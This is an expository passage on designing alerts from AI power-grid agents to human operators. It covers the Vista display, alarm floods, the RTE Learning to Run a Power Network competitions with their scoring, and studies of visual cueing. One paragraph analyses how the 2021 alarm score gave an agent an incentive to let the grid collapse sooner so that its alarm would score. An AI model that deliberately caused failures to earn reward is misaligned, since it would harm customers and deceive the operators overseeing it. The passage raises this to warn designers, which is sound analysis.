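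This works only if the stated likelihoods are right. An engineer can check them by counting how many "probable" alerts turn out to be real, but at 60 alerts in 10,000 hours that takes more than a year, during which the grid and the agent may both change. Operators may also learn to ignore the lower level altogether, in which case they would miss 10 of the 48 real events in the example.

Likelihood by itself is also a poor guide to urgency. An operator should usually look into a 2 percent chance of a regional blackout before a 60 percent chance of a faulty thermometer. Designers therefore need a way to combine the likelihood of a problem with the harm it would do if ignored.

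### The NASA mission-control system

Engineers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston had such a system in the 1990s. They watched the Space Shuttle's engines through pressures, temperatures and voltages sent down from orbit. If something seemed wrong while an engine was firing, they had to decide quickly whether to stop it, since carrying on could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

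*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes Vista, a project that tried to make these decisions easier. Its second version, described in *Vista Goes Online* (Barry, Horvitz and colleagues), went into service in 1993. The software used incoming data to calculate the probability of each possible fault, including a broken sensor. When the probability of any fault passed a low threshold, the screen listed the possible faults with their probabilities, most likely first, and the recommended actions in order of expected benefit. The first version could also rank faults by the expected harm from a delay in looking at them.

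To decide what else belonged on the screen, Horvitz and Barry defined the expected value of revealed information. The computer has all the data, while the engineer sees only some of it. The computer works out which action an expert would choose from the data on the screen, then which action the expert would choose with one more item added. It uses all the data to judge how well each action is likely to turn out, and allows for the time the expert needs to read the display. The net value of the extra item is

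(expected value of the action chosen with the item) − (expected value of the action chosen without it)

Suppose the grid operator at 5:40 sees only the two line loadings, tries the fourth route first, and has a 60 percent chance of relieving the lines in time. If the display also showed that the route was already in use, the operator would go straight to cutting consumption, and the chance would rise to 89 percent, after allowing for the few seconds it takes to read the extra information.

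The agent's full switching record contains the same fact, but an operator who spent five minutes reading it might have only a 50 percent chance, less than with no extra information. A fact that would not change the operator's action, such as exactly where the lightning struck, has no value here and takes time to read.

This version assumes an operator who makes expert decisions from whatever is on the screen. Horvitz and Barry thought it suited live Shuttle operations, where only experts made the decisions. For less experienced operators, they proposed the expected value of displayed information, which replaces the ideal expert with a model of what the operator is likely to believe and do. They asked expert trainers to build these models, and the trainers found it easiest to start from the expert's model and remove whatever trainees tend not to know.

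An out-of-the-loop operator doesn't fit either version neatly, because they may have an expert's knowledge of the grid but an outdated picture of its current state. To choose the right fact for them, the software would need to estimate what they have noticed since two o'clock, which is hard to observe.

Both methods also depend on the computer's model of the process. If the model leaves out a kind of fault, the software may hide the readings that point to it. Horvitz and Barry recognized this danger and wanted to add ways for the system to estimate its own reliability. They also kept all the data easy to reach and left each subsystem's panel in the same place when it grew or shrank, so engineers did not have to hunt for it. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but give no measurements of whether engineers made better decisions with Vista.

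### When to interrupt

The same reasoning can help a machine decide when to interrupt someone who is busy with something else. The expected value of interrupting is the cost of the delay it avoids, minus the cost of breaking off the current task. If each minute of delay costs k, the operator would otherwise look at the screen in d minutes, and breaking off costs I, the machine should interrupt when

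k × d > I

Suppose the operator is three minutes from the end of a switching sequence, and breaking off would do as much harm as losing ten minutes' work. If each minute of delay does as much harm as losing five minutes' work, waiting for the sequence to end is equivalent to losing 15 minutes' work, and the machine should interrupt. If each minute of delay is equivalent to losing only two, the total is six, and the alert can wait until the sequence is finished.

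An alert may cause a mistake in whatever the operator was doing, as interruptions did for the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study. But waiting for a good moment relies on the operator looking at the screen soon. An operator who has stopped following the process may not look for an hour, and d is then much larger than the designer expected.

### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE also found that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

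A flood like this can happen even if every alarm is correct. One fault disturbs many parts of a plant, and each part can set off its own alarm. If designers apply the decision rule to each sensor separately, all of these alarms may pass, since something really is wrong. But the twentieth alarm from the same fault tells the operator little new and takes up time when time is scarcest. Designers should instead consider what each alarm adds to the ones already on the screen, as Horvitz and Barry did for displays.

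Industry guidance mostly deals with the problem by limiting the number of alarms. The two main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and IEC 62682, an international standard for alarm systems in process plants. The usual benchmark is an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator during normal operation. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

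About 110 detectors are enough to reach the first limit, even if each sends an alert only about every 18 hours, like the one in the base-rate example. An operator responsible for all of them would get six alerts an hour, the most that the benchmark allows, and usually only one alert in each two-hour period would be real.

A limit on the number of alarms doesn't specify which ones to remove, so designers can meet it by raising every threshold until the system misses real problems. Some power grid researchers have turned the limit into an attention budget. Each alert uses part of the budget, so an agent has to choose which alerts to send. Cutting MISO's long list of potential violations to ten during the Ohio blackout would have helped only if the right lines had stayed on it.

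## How can an agent tell the operator which part of a power grid needs attention?

An agent allowed only a few alerts has to choose them carefully, and on a power grid it also has to tell the operator where to look. The French grid company RTE tested both skills in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of public competitions in which participants submitted agents to control a simulated grid.

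The first rounds scored only how well the agents ran the grid. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) explains that the agents improved but were still far from perfect, so no company would let them run a grid alone and operators would not trust them. In 2021, RTE therefore also required agents to warn that they were about to fail and name the area where the trouble would start. In 2023, agents had to name individual lines whose loss they could not handle.

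### The 2021 competition

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) describe the 2021 round, which attracted 100 participants, in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. They designed it with out-of-the-loop operators in mind. Such operators are "not aware of what or where the problem is" when they have to intervene, so an alarm had to come early and show where the problem was.

The agents controlled about a third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a test grid many researchers use. Every five minutes, an agent received the flow on each line and the production and consumption at each point, and then chose an action. It could connect or disconnect a line, rearrange the connections inside one substation or, at a cost, change the output of power plants. It had more than 70,000 possible switching actions. The agent could first try an action in a simulator, as a human operator would, but it had no advance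 information about which line would fail next. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, and the agent lost as soon as any customers lost power.

A second program, the opponent, attacked the grid about once a day, at random times, by disconnecting one of ten lines for two to eight hours. It chose heavily loaded lines more often, up to four times as often as the least attacked line. *Opponent Modeling*, a page in the manual for RTE's open-source grid simulator Grid2Op, relates this opponent to the N-1 rule that many grid companies follow. The attacks came at the same times for every participant but not always on the same lines, so the ranking depended partly on luck.

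RTE tested the agents on 24 scenarios, each lasting a simulated week. The cost of running the grid, including any blackouts, made up 70 percent of the score, and the alarms made up the other 30 percent. The competition's scoring code in Grid2Op uses the same weights.

### The attention budget

Each agent had an attention budget of at most 3, which stood for the operator's available attention. Each alarm cost 1, and an agent with less than that left had to stay silent. In every five-minute step without an alarm, the budget recovered a little, at a rate of 1.5 per day. A day has 288 such steps, so if b is the current budget, the next one is

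b − 1 after an alarm, and

min(3, b + 1.5/288) otherwise.

The budget therefore took 16 hours to recover from one alarm and two days to refill from empty. An agent that started the week with a full budget could send at most 13 alarms that week.

This is much stricter than the usual industry benchmark for plant alarms, which allows one every ten minutes, or 144 a day. But most plant alarms need only a quick look or a small adjustment, while these required the operator to study the grid and prepare to take over.

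### What an alarm was worth

Marot and colleagues decided that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm earned no points if it came in the last ten minutes before a blackout, which left too little time for a study, or more than an hour ahead, when it was not specific enough. Between those limits, an alarm earned fewer points the further it was from 35 minutes, and it got only two thirds of the credit if it named the wrong area.

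| Time before the blackout | Score with the right area | Score with the wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 |
| 30 or 40 minutes | 96 | 64 |
| 25 or 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |
| 20 or 50 minutes | 64 | 43 |
| 15 or 55 minutes | 36 | 24 |
| 10 minutes or less, or an hour or more | −200 | −200 |

An agent that let the grid black out without sending a valid alarm scored −200 for that scenario. If an agent sent several valid alarms before a blackout, only the best one counted. An agent that got through the week without a blackout scored 100, however many alarms it sent.

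The scores in the table follow the formula

100 × [1 − (error / 25)²] × F

where the error is the number of minutes by which the alarm missed the 35-minute mark, and F is 1 for the right area and two thirds for the wrong one. In one November scenario, for example, the winning agent sent its best alarm 40 minutes before the blackout and named the wrong area. The error was 5 minutes, so the timing was worth 1 − (5/25)² = 0.96. Two thirds of that gives a score of 64, which is what Marot and colleagues report.

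The formula printed in their paper does not square the error, so the same alarm would score only 53. The published version and the preprint both print it this way, but the results in both fit the squared formula. Seven of the nine valid alarms in the results missed the 35-minute mark, and all seven scores match the squared formula rather than the printed one. The code for a closely related reward in Grid2Op also squares the error, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. Squaring makes the scoring more forgiving, because an alarm five or even ten minutes off loses few points.

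In the same code, an area counts as right if it contains one of the lines that protective equipment disconnected first in the final cascade. An alarm that names more than one area gets no extra credit, even if one of them is right, because an agent could otherwise name all three every time.

Agents lost no points for a needless alarm, so the only reason to hold one back was to save budget. Suppose an agent has just enough budget for one alarm. It estimates a 10 percent chance of a blackout in the next half hour or so, and a 20 percent chance of one in the 16 hours after that. If a blackout happens, a perfect alarm raises the score from −200 to 100, a gain of 300 points. Sending the alarm now gains 0.1 × 300 = 30 points on average. But the agent then can't send another for 16 hours, which loses an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × 300 = 54 points if it would have predicted the later blackout, so it should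 wait. With a full budget, the agent should send the alarm, because it would still have two left.

This scoring also gives an agent an incentive to let the grid collapse sooner. Suppose an agent sent an alarm 35 minutes ago and predicts that the grid will collapse sometime in the next hour whatever it does. If the grid collapses now, the agent gets up to 100 points for the alarm. If the agent keeps the grid running for another half hour and has no budget for a second alarm, the first one expires and the agent gets −200. The 70 percent of the score that covers operation counters this incentive by rewarding the agent for keeping the grid running. Marot and colleagues found no sign that any of the failures they examined were deliberate, but designers who train an agent directly on a score like this should keep checking for deliberate failures.

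### What the best agents managed

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. Xd_silly sent a valid alarm in five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina in four. The preprint of the same paper (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) lists alarm scores of 51.94 for the winner, 31.17 for the runner-up, 29.61 for the third agent and 6.17 for the fourth. An agent that survived 16 scenarios and never sent an alarm would score zero, so the leaders gained points by sending alarms.

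Eight failures are too few to say much about how reliable the warnings were. Five out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent.

The agents did worst at telling the operator where to look. Of the nine valid alarms, only one got full credit for the area. Random guessing among three areas would have got about three right. With so few alarms, the difference could be bad luck, and some alarms may have named more than one area, but these results give no evidence that the agents could locate the trouble.

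The two agents had seven failures between them without a valid alarm. In six, the agent sent an alarm only ten minutes before the blackout. In the other, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes ahead, then ran out of budget. So the agents nearly always warned before a blackout, but often too late. According to Marot and colleagues, the late alarms typically came just after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. The agent could not have predicted the attack, and without the line it could not keep the grid running long enough for an alarm to be useful.

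The winner seems to have done better because it planned ahead. It used a neural network to predict quickly how an action would change the line loadings, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and tested the most promising ones in the simulator. If it found a sequence that would clear an overload, it sent no alarm. SupremaciaChina chose good actions from a prepared list but did not plan several steps ahead, and it quickly sent an alarm when an overload appeared. It sent 0.78 alarms a day and had too little budget for an alarm 10 percent of the time, compared with 0.63 alarms a day and 1.5 percent of the time for the winner.

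One January scenario shows the difference. On the third evening, both agents struggled during an attack. Xd_silly recovered with four actions. SupremaciaChina, which had already used up its budget, made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout, and then lost the grid. Xd_silly kept the grid running until 95 minutes before the end of the week. It had saved enough budget to send an alarm 20 minutes before it failed, but the alarm named the wrong area.

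But the budget sometimes made the agents look better than they were. In two other scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm at close to the ideal time, which was also when their budget ran out. Marot and colleagues think the agents would have sent more alarms if they could.

Most of the alarms were also false, in the sense that no blackout followed. At 0.63 a day, the winner must have sent roughly 80 alarms over all the scenarios, and it failed only eight times. An operator who received them would have prepared to take over about 16 times for each blackout preceded by a valid alarm. That may be worthwhile when a blackout is at stake, but the cry-wolf effect described earlier could set in.

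### Why a more capable agent is harder to warn about

Marot and colleagues also tested some simple alarm rules. The first rule sent an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded, and named the area with the overload. They combined it with two agents. One did nothing to run the grid, and the other tried many actions in the simulator and chose the best. Both agents failed at some point in all 24 scenarios of this test. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of the 24 for the agent that did nothing, and in 10 for the agent that acted.

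The second rule also checked for possible overloads by simulating, at each step, the loss of each line that the opponent could attack. If any loss would push a line above a set loading, and there had been no recent alarm, the rule sent an alarm for the area where the overload would appear. This raised the number of valid alarms from 14 to 21 for the agent that did nothing, and from 10 to 13 for the agent that acted.

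With 24 scenarios, the gap between 14 and 10 could easily be chance, but the gap between 21 and 13 is harder to attribute to chance. There is also good reason to expect a gap. If an agent does nothing, a missing line and an overload almost always lead to a blackout, so the rule is nearly always right. A capable agent clears most overloads, and the rule doesn't distinguish those from the ones the agent will fail to clear.

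Suppose the rule sends an alarm in 20 separate emergencies. On the same grid, an agent that does nothing fails in 18 of them, so 90 percent of the alarms are justified, while a capable agent fails in only two, so 90 percent are false. The 20 alarms would also use up more than 13 days of attention budget, and the agent might have none left when it needed help.

The remaining failures are also harder to recognise. A capable agent already handles the simple problems, so it fails in complicated situations or straight after a sudden attack. When it fails also depends on its own next actions, so a good alarm has to predict those too. The alarm has to predict the problems the agent could not solve, much as Bainbridge's operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate.

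This makes it misleading to compare alarm systems attached to different agents. An alarm that works well for a poor agent may stop working when engineers improve the agent, so they would have to retest the alarm after every upgrade.

### Alerts about single lines

The 2021 agents had to predict when they would fail, which depended on when and where the opponent would strike. The attacks were random, so the agents could not predict them. In the 2023 competition, agents instead had to identify the lines whose loss they could not handle. To give a useful alert, an agent no longer had to know whether a line would fail. It could simulate the loss and estimate whether it would cope.

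*Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, whose agent won, describes the new competition. The grid was much larger, with 118 substations and 186 lines, and about 30 percent of its electricity came from renewable sources. Participants could train their agents on 832 simulated weeks of data, or almost 16 years. The agents had to send an alert when they predicted that they could not handle a contingency in the next hour. Artelys notes that a poor agent should send many alerts and that a perfect one would never need to send any.

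In 2021, an area alarm was correct if it pointed to an area where the final cascade started, which may be some distance from the line whose loss caused it. A line alert identifies that line in advance. This is much more precise than an area with a dozen or so substations, but the alert doesn't show which lines would then overload, so the operator still has to work out the consequences.

In the earlier example of the three lines, the operator could have learned from such an alert, before the lightning struck, that the agent could not handle the loss of any one of them. A prudent operator might then have asked a power plant to start up while there was still time.

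### When an alert pays

Grid2Op includes a default reward for training agents to send these alerts. In the code, the reward scores an alert only if the opponent takes out the line, then checks whether the grid blacks out within the next 12 steps, or one hour.

| | Blackout within an hour | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent had sent an alert** | +2 | −1 |
| **The agent had not sent an alert** | −10 | +1 |

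Let p be the probability that the grid will black out within an hour if it loses the line. A needless alert is 2 points worse than correct silence, and a warned blackout is 12 points better than an unwarned one. By the alert decision rule from the previous section, the agent should therefore send an alert when

p / (1 − p) > 2/12

which simplifies to p > 1/7, or about 14 percent.

For example, if p is 30 percent, an alert loses 0.1 points on average, but silence loses 2.3. If p is 5 percent, an alert loses 0.85 and silence gains 0.45.

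The threshold is only as good as the four numbers used to calculate it, and the simulator's developers chose those numbers rather than measuring the harm that alerts and blackouts do. If an unwarned blackout scored −100 instead of −10, the threshold would fall from 14 percent to about 2 percent, and the operator would get many more alerts. The competition's assistant score also used a separate function, so the threshold there may not have been 14 percent.

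The probability p also leaves out how likely the line is to fail. Suppose that losing either of two lines would cause a blackout with a probability of 50 percent, but one crosses a forest in a storm and the other runs through calm weather. The default reward gives the agent the same reason to alert the operator to both, although the operator should check the line in the storm first. To rank the alerts, the agent would have to multiply p by the probability of losing the line, which it could estimate from the weather and the line's history.

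Alerts about lines that stay in service don't affect this reward. An agent could therefore keep an alert on a weak line all day and be penalised only if the opponent took out the line and the grid survived. It would have to repeat the alert at every five-minute step, because the code only counts an alert sent in the same step in which the line goes out, before the agent can see the loss.

This makes the 2023 alerts more like a map of weak points that the agent updates every five minutes than a call for help. Operators could check the map whenever they had time, which could help them stay in the loop. But an operator who has stopped looking at the screens will not see it, and the agent is not rewarded for deciding which weak point is serious enough to interrupt someone.

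### A simple alert agent

Grid2Op (2023) comes with a simple agent that participants could use as a starting point for their own. At each step, it goes through these stages:

1. It decides on its own action for the step, which by default is at most to reconnect a line that is out.
2. For each line it may send alerts about, it simulates taking that action and losing the line, then looks at the grid five minutes later.
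3. It ranks the lines by how many overloads their loss would cause. If two lines cause the same number, the one that leads to the highest loading comes first. A loss that would black out the grid at once goes to the top.
4. It sends alerts for the worst 30 percent of these lines at most, and only if losing the line would push the loading somewhere to at least 99 percent of the limit.

The 30 percent cap is similar to the attention budget, but it limits how many lines the agent can name at once instead of how often it can send an alert. If half the lines are dangerous to lose, the agent leaves some out. The agent has no way to reduce repeated alerts on the same few lines, even if the operator gets them three days in a row.

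This agent would not have helped in the three-line example. Losing one line would have left the other two at 90 percent, which is below the threshold, so the agent would not have sent an alert. The overload was due ten minutes later, but the agent looks only five minutes ahead. An agent that used the hour-ahead forecast could have sent alerts from about 4:50, nearly an hour before the overload.

The agent can also make the opposite mistake and send unnecessary alerts. It checks whether losing a line would cause an overload, but not whether a capable agent could clear that overload afterwards. If a team attached it to a strong agent, it would send alerts about many lines whose loss the strong agent could handle easily. The simple rules had the same problem in 2021.

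A more accurate method would simulate the agent as well as the grid. For each line, a program would remove the line, let the agent respond for a simulated hour, and check whether the grid survived. It would repeat this with different forecasts to estimate p, because demand and renewable output are uncertain. With 12 steps an hour, 20 lines and 50 forecasts, the program would have to simulate 12,000 steps every five minutes of real time, in addition to the simulations the agent runs to choose its actions. This would take a lot of computation, but it would estimate what the operator cares about, which is how likely the grid is to survive the loss of each line with the agent in control.

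### The 2023 results

In the 2023 competition the assistant score, which measured the alerts, made up 25 percent of the total, according to the scoring code in Grid2Op (2023). Running the grid counted for 60 percent and using renewable energy for 15 percent. Artelys reports the results of the best three agents:

| Agent | Total | Running the grid | Renewable energy | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
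| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys won the competition because of its alerts. The second-placed agent was slightly better at running the grid and much better at using renewable energy, but Artelys gained about three points in the total score from its better alerts and won by less than one point.

Artelys takes the score as a sign that its agent was better at foreseeing its own failures, which is plausible but not certain. If the assistant score works like the default reward, an agent also earns points when it sends no alert and copes with the loss of a line, so an agent that rarely fails can score well without sending any alerts. But the first two agents ran the grid about equally well, so the difference in their assistant scores probably comes mostly from the alerts.

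The rise in the winning score from 51.94 in 2021 to 61.13 in 2023 does not show that agents got better at warning operators, because the two competitions used different grids and scoring scales. It would be more useful to know how many alerts each agent sent, how many blackouts it had warned about and how often it named a line it could have lost safely, but Artelys does not report these figures.

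### Learning when to send an alert

After the 2021 competition, Marot and colleagues concluded that simple rules were not enough for capable agents and recommended trying to learn the alarms from data. SupremaciaChina, one of the best agents, already did this in part. Besides its rules, it had a trained model that estimated, as a percentage, how appropriate an alarm was at that moment, and the agent could send one when the estimate passed 70 percent. Adding the model to the rules raised the alarm score by only a few points on practice scenarios, and the agent still ran out of budget much more often than the winner.

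A learned model is easier to train for line alerts than for the 2021 alarms. Engineers can take a saved state of the simulated grid, remove a line, let the agent run the grid for an hour and record whether it blacks out. They can repeat this thousands of times with different states and lines, then train a model to predict the result from the grid's state. Engineers run the slow simulations in advance, so the model can estimate p for each line in a fraction of a second in the control room.

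As with graded alerts, the stated probabilities have to be accurate. An overconfident model might estimate 5 percent when the true figure is 20 percent. Under the default reward, the agent would then send no alert when it should send one. A model that always ranked the lines correctly could still have this problem, so engineers have to check the probabilities separately from the ranking.

Such a model learns the weaknesses of one particular agent. Retraining the agent changes its weaknesses, so engineers have to run the simulations again. The model is also least reliable in situations unlike its training data, where the agent is most likely to fail. To guard against this, engineers can train several models on different parts of the data and treat disagreement between them as a reason to send an alert, although models trained on similar data may all be wrong in the same way.

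Researchers have studied how agents should act much more than how they should warn operators. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys agents that learn to control the grid by trial and error, including those from the competitions. It groups the design choices by topics such as which actions the agent can choose from, what it can observe and how to reward it, but no heading in that part of the survey is about alerts.

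### No operator took part

The main limit of both competitions is that no human received the alarms or alerts. In 2021 an alarm had no effect on the simulated grid, and the agent kept running the grid alone until the grid failed or the week ended. The scores therefore measure whether an agent can predict its own failures, but not whether an operator could have used the warning to prevent one.

The attention budget is also an assumption. Marot and colleagues did not measure how quickly operators recover from an alarm, and real operators surely do not recover at a constant 1.5 alarms a day in both calm and stormy conditions. Marot and colleagues also chose the 35 minutes by judgement, and say later competitions could change it. If operators needed only 15 minutes, alarms that scored 36 points should have received the maximum score.

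Marot and colleagues present the competition as a test of trust. They use a formula by Charles Green in which trust requires credibility, reliability and intimacy (the quality of the relationship over time). In the competition, naming an area stood for credibility, good operation and timely alarms for reliability, and the attention budget for intimacy. These are reasonable requirements for an agent, but a person may still distrust an agent that scores well on all of them, or trust one that doesn't deserve it.

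The competitions also did not show whether alerts would remain accurate on a real grid. In a separate part of the 2023 competition, participants had to move their agents to a more realistic simulator. The Artelys agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after more training. But this score covered only running the grid and using renewable energy, not alerts. An agent may perform fairly well in a new simulator and still misjudge which line losses the grid can withstand, because its alerts depend on simulating those losses accurately.

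Grid companies have run into more basic obstacles. In slides collected in TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and part of Germany, says its data is inconsistent and it needs faster calculations to handle a large grid. Simulating the loss of every important line every few minutes requires many more calculations. TenneT, the Dutch grid company, says its model of the grid changes constantly, while the competitions used a fixed one.

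TenneT was also building its tool for a different purpose, to help operators plan the day's switching rather than replace them. The tool therefore had to offer several strategies that operators could understand and choose between. An operator who gets only the name of a line still has to find a remedy. In the 2021 competition, the agent sent an alarm after it had failed to find a remedy itself, so an operator would often have started with the hardest problems and no suggestions.

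## What happens when operators are told where to look?

The grid competitions rewarded agents for naming the right area or line, on the assumption that this would help an operator. Psychologists have studied a simpler form of this help, called cueing, in which a machine marks a place while a person searches for a target. People usually find a marked target faster, but they can miss something more important that the machine did not mark.

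### The target the machine did not mark

Much of the early research was about military displays. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, studied helmet-mounted displays for the US Army Research Laboratory. In this line of experiments, people searched a projected landscape for targets, and the display pointed to some of them. The same researchers reported in 1999 that people found the marked targets faster but missed more of the unmarked ones, even when the unmarked ones were more important.

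In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel flew an unmanned aircraft while searching for camouflaged targets. The display marked some of the targets, with either 100 or 75 percent accuracy. The marks helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Yeh describes the same trade-off in her dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000).

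This is attentional tunnelling, in which someone concentrates on one place for so long that they miss things elsewhere they would otherwise notice. Yeh also found that people noticed an unexpected target alongside a marked object more often when the marks were only partly reliable. Someone who knows that a mark may be wrong has a reason to keep looking around. So making a pointer more accurate may also make operators more likely to miss whatever it leaves out.

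A person can also miss an unmarked target because they stop searching once they have found a marked one. Psychologists call this satisfaction of search. A grid operator who follows an alert to an overloaded line and relieves it may feel the job is done, even though a second line in another region is also overloaded.

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people to find one object among 48 in a room, with or without cues from a headset. The cues made the search faster and more accurate, but people sometimes followed incorrect cues too readily.

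Even a correct mark may not help people understand what they are looking at. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025), in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, tracked the eyes of 20 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. The cues affected where people looked but not how well they processed what they saw. The same limit probably applies to diagnosing a grid, although finding a letter is a much simpler task.

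### Trained operators searching the sea floor

Trained people may gain less from cues. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 military personnel whose training included searching sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Each set of images contained five objects of the main type they had to find and five of other types. In three of the four sessions, a program drew dashed circles around objects it identified as the main type. Like the real systems it imitated, the program missed some objects of that type and circled some harmless ones. The researchers withheld its error rates.

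When rested, participants found 79.4 percent of the main targets with the circles and 78.7 percent without, a difference of about one target out of the 180 in each condition. They took 103 minutes on average with the circles and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference in time is weak. They accepted 27 percent of the wrong circles they saw and rejected 22 percent of the correct ones.

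The task may explain why the circles didn't help. Participants had to go through all the images anyway, because the program might have missed something, so the circles could not save them much searching. Each circle also gave them another decision to make. A pointer is likely to be more useful to an operator who can stop looking once they have found the problem.

The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did their last two sessions at 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. They still found about 80 percent of the main targets, but their trust in the program fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. They also became worse at telling their correct finds from their mistakes, mainly because they grew more confident in the mistakes. In real missions, the navy uses confidence ratings to help decide what to send to investigate an object.

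Nobody did the task without circles while tired, so the experiment can't show whether the circles kept performance up. Smith and colleagues doubt that they did, because tired operators in one of their earlier studies did well without circles. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret, since by the last session people had both lost sleep and seen many more of the program's errors.

The experiment could have tested for tunnelling, because the program was not meant to circle the five objects of other types. But the published results include detections of those objects only in the false-alarm rate, so they don't show whether the circles led people to overlook the objects.

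### What a pointer saves and what it costs

A simple model shows how much time a pointer can save. An operator has to find one problem that could be in any of N places, and each place takes equally long to check. Without help, they check (N + 1)/2 places on average. Now a program marks one place, and it is right with probability a. The operator checks that place first and, if the program is wrong, searches the rest. This takes

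1 + (1 − a) N/2

checks on average, so the pointer saves

(aN − 1)/2

checks. The saving grows in a straight line with the pointer's accuracy. It is zero when a = 1/N, which is how often a random pointer would be right.

With 20 places to check and 15 seconds for each, an unaided search takes 10.5 checks on average, or just over two and a half minutes. A pointer that is right 80 percent of the time cuts this to three checks, or 45 seconds, which saves nearly two of the ten minutes the grid operator has to act. Every further ten percentage points of accuracy would save one more check.

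But the model assumes that there is only one problem. Let q be the chance of a second problem that the program has not marked, d the amount by which the pointer lowers the operator's chance of noticing it, and H the harm if they miss it. The pointer is worth having when

time saved > q × d × H

This example measures both the harm and the time saved in minutes of work. Suppose the pointer lowers the chance of noticing a second problem from 80 to 60 percent, so d is 0.2, and missing that problem does harm equal to 1,000 minutes of work. If 5 percent of emergencies have a second problem, the pointer does an average of ten minutes of harm per emergency and saves only two minutes. If 0.5 percent do, it does one minute of harm and still saves two, so it is worth having.

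A better program leaves fewer problems unmarked, which lowers q. But if operators respond as Yeh's participants did, it also raises d, because they look around less. Halving q while tripling d would leave the operators worse off. To judge a pointer, a company therefore has to measure both its accuracy and how often operators notice unmarked problems with and without it.

### Ways to reduce the cost

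Smith and colleagues suggest putting a confidence value next to each mark, though they say it is still an open question whether this helps. It might encourage people to look beyond doubtful marks, as partly reliable cues seemed to do in Yeh's research. It would help less with high-confidence marks, which are the most likely to stop people looking elsewhere.

The kind of mistake also matters, because an obvious one may damage trust but is easy to reject. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Madhavan and others in which people trusted and relied on an aid less when it made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on the difficult ones. But in a luggage-screening experiment by Chavaillaz and others, people found threats more accurately when the system's false alarms were on objects that looked clearly different from threats.

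The program can also mark several candidates. In the model with 20 places, an operator given a single mark that is right 60 percent of the time needs five checks on average. If the program adds two more candidates, raising the chance that one of the marks is right to 85 percent, and the operator checks them in order of likelihood, the average falls to about three. Having to compare candidates also makes the operator less likely to accept the first one without thinking. But each extra mark draws attention away from the others, and marking half the lines on a map helps very little.

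Designers can also keep the whole process in view. A mark on top of the scene adds clutter and may cover something important, but a mark on a separate display makes people look back and forth. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) studied this trade-off in two experiments in *Head Up versus Head Down*. In a control room, the choice is between highlighting a line on the main map and listing it on another screen. Highlighting it on the map at least leaves its neighbours visible.

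A program could also show where the operator does not need to look. In visual search, knowing what to ignore helps, though less than knowing what to look for (Addleman and Störmer, 2026, *Cue informativeness modulates attention benefits for both target and distractor cueing*). Their example is an object's colour rather than its location. On a grid map, greying out the regions that the program classifies as safe would narrow the search, but a mistake could be very serious, because it would direct the operator away from the region with the problem.

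### Hypervision

Some grid researchers want to guide operators' attention all day, not just in an emergency. Under today's supervision, according to Marot and colleagues, operators watch alarms on many screens and work out for themselves which ones matter. The researchers contrast this with "hypervision", in which a system combines information from many programs into tasks, ranks the tasks and presents them on a single interface.

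A task, such as preventing an overload on a particular line, would come with a priority, the time left, the likely cause, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. Many tasks would come from forecasts, so operators could deal with a problem before it set off any alarm. Operators could add tasks, change their order, pause them or pass them to a colleague.

Ranking the tasks is difficult. In an example from Marot and colleagues, an operator starts work at 7:00 in the morning with two forecast problems. One could occur in the first area at about 9:00, and three actions could correct it. The other could occur in the second area at about 8:30, and the only remedy is a preventive action that the operator has to start within a couple of minutes. But the forecast may be wrong, and the action could also affect the first area. By 8:00 a new simulation shows that the first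 problem has disappeared, so waiting was the right choice there.

The most urgent task is therefore the one with the earliest deadline for a decision, which may not be the one that would do the most damage. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call this deadline the last time to decide:

last time to decide = time by which the action must work − time the action takes

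In the three-line example, losing any of the lines would become dangerous once demand passed 2,000 megawatts, at about 5:50. If a power plant takes two hours to start, the operator has to decide by 3:50 whether to start it. A hypervision system could have created this task at 2:00, when the agent committed the fourth route. The operator would then have had almost two hours to consider it, and would have known at 5:40 that the route was in use.

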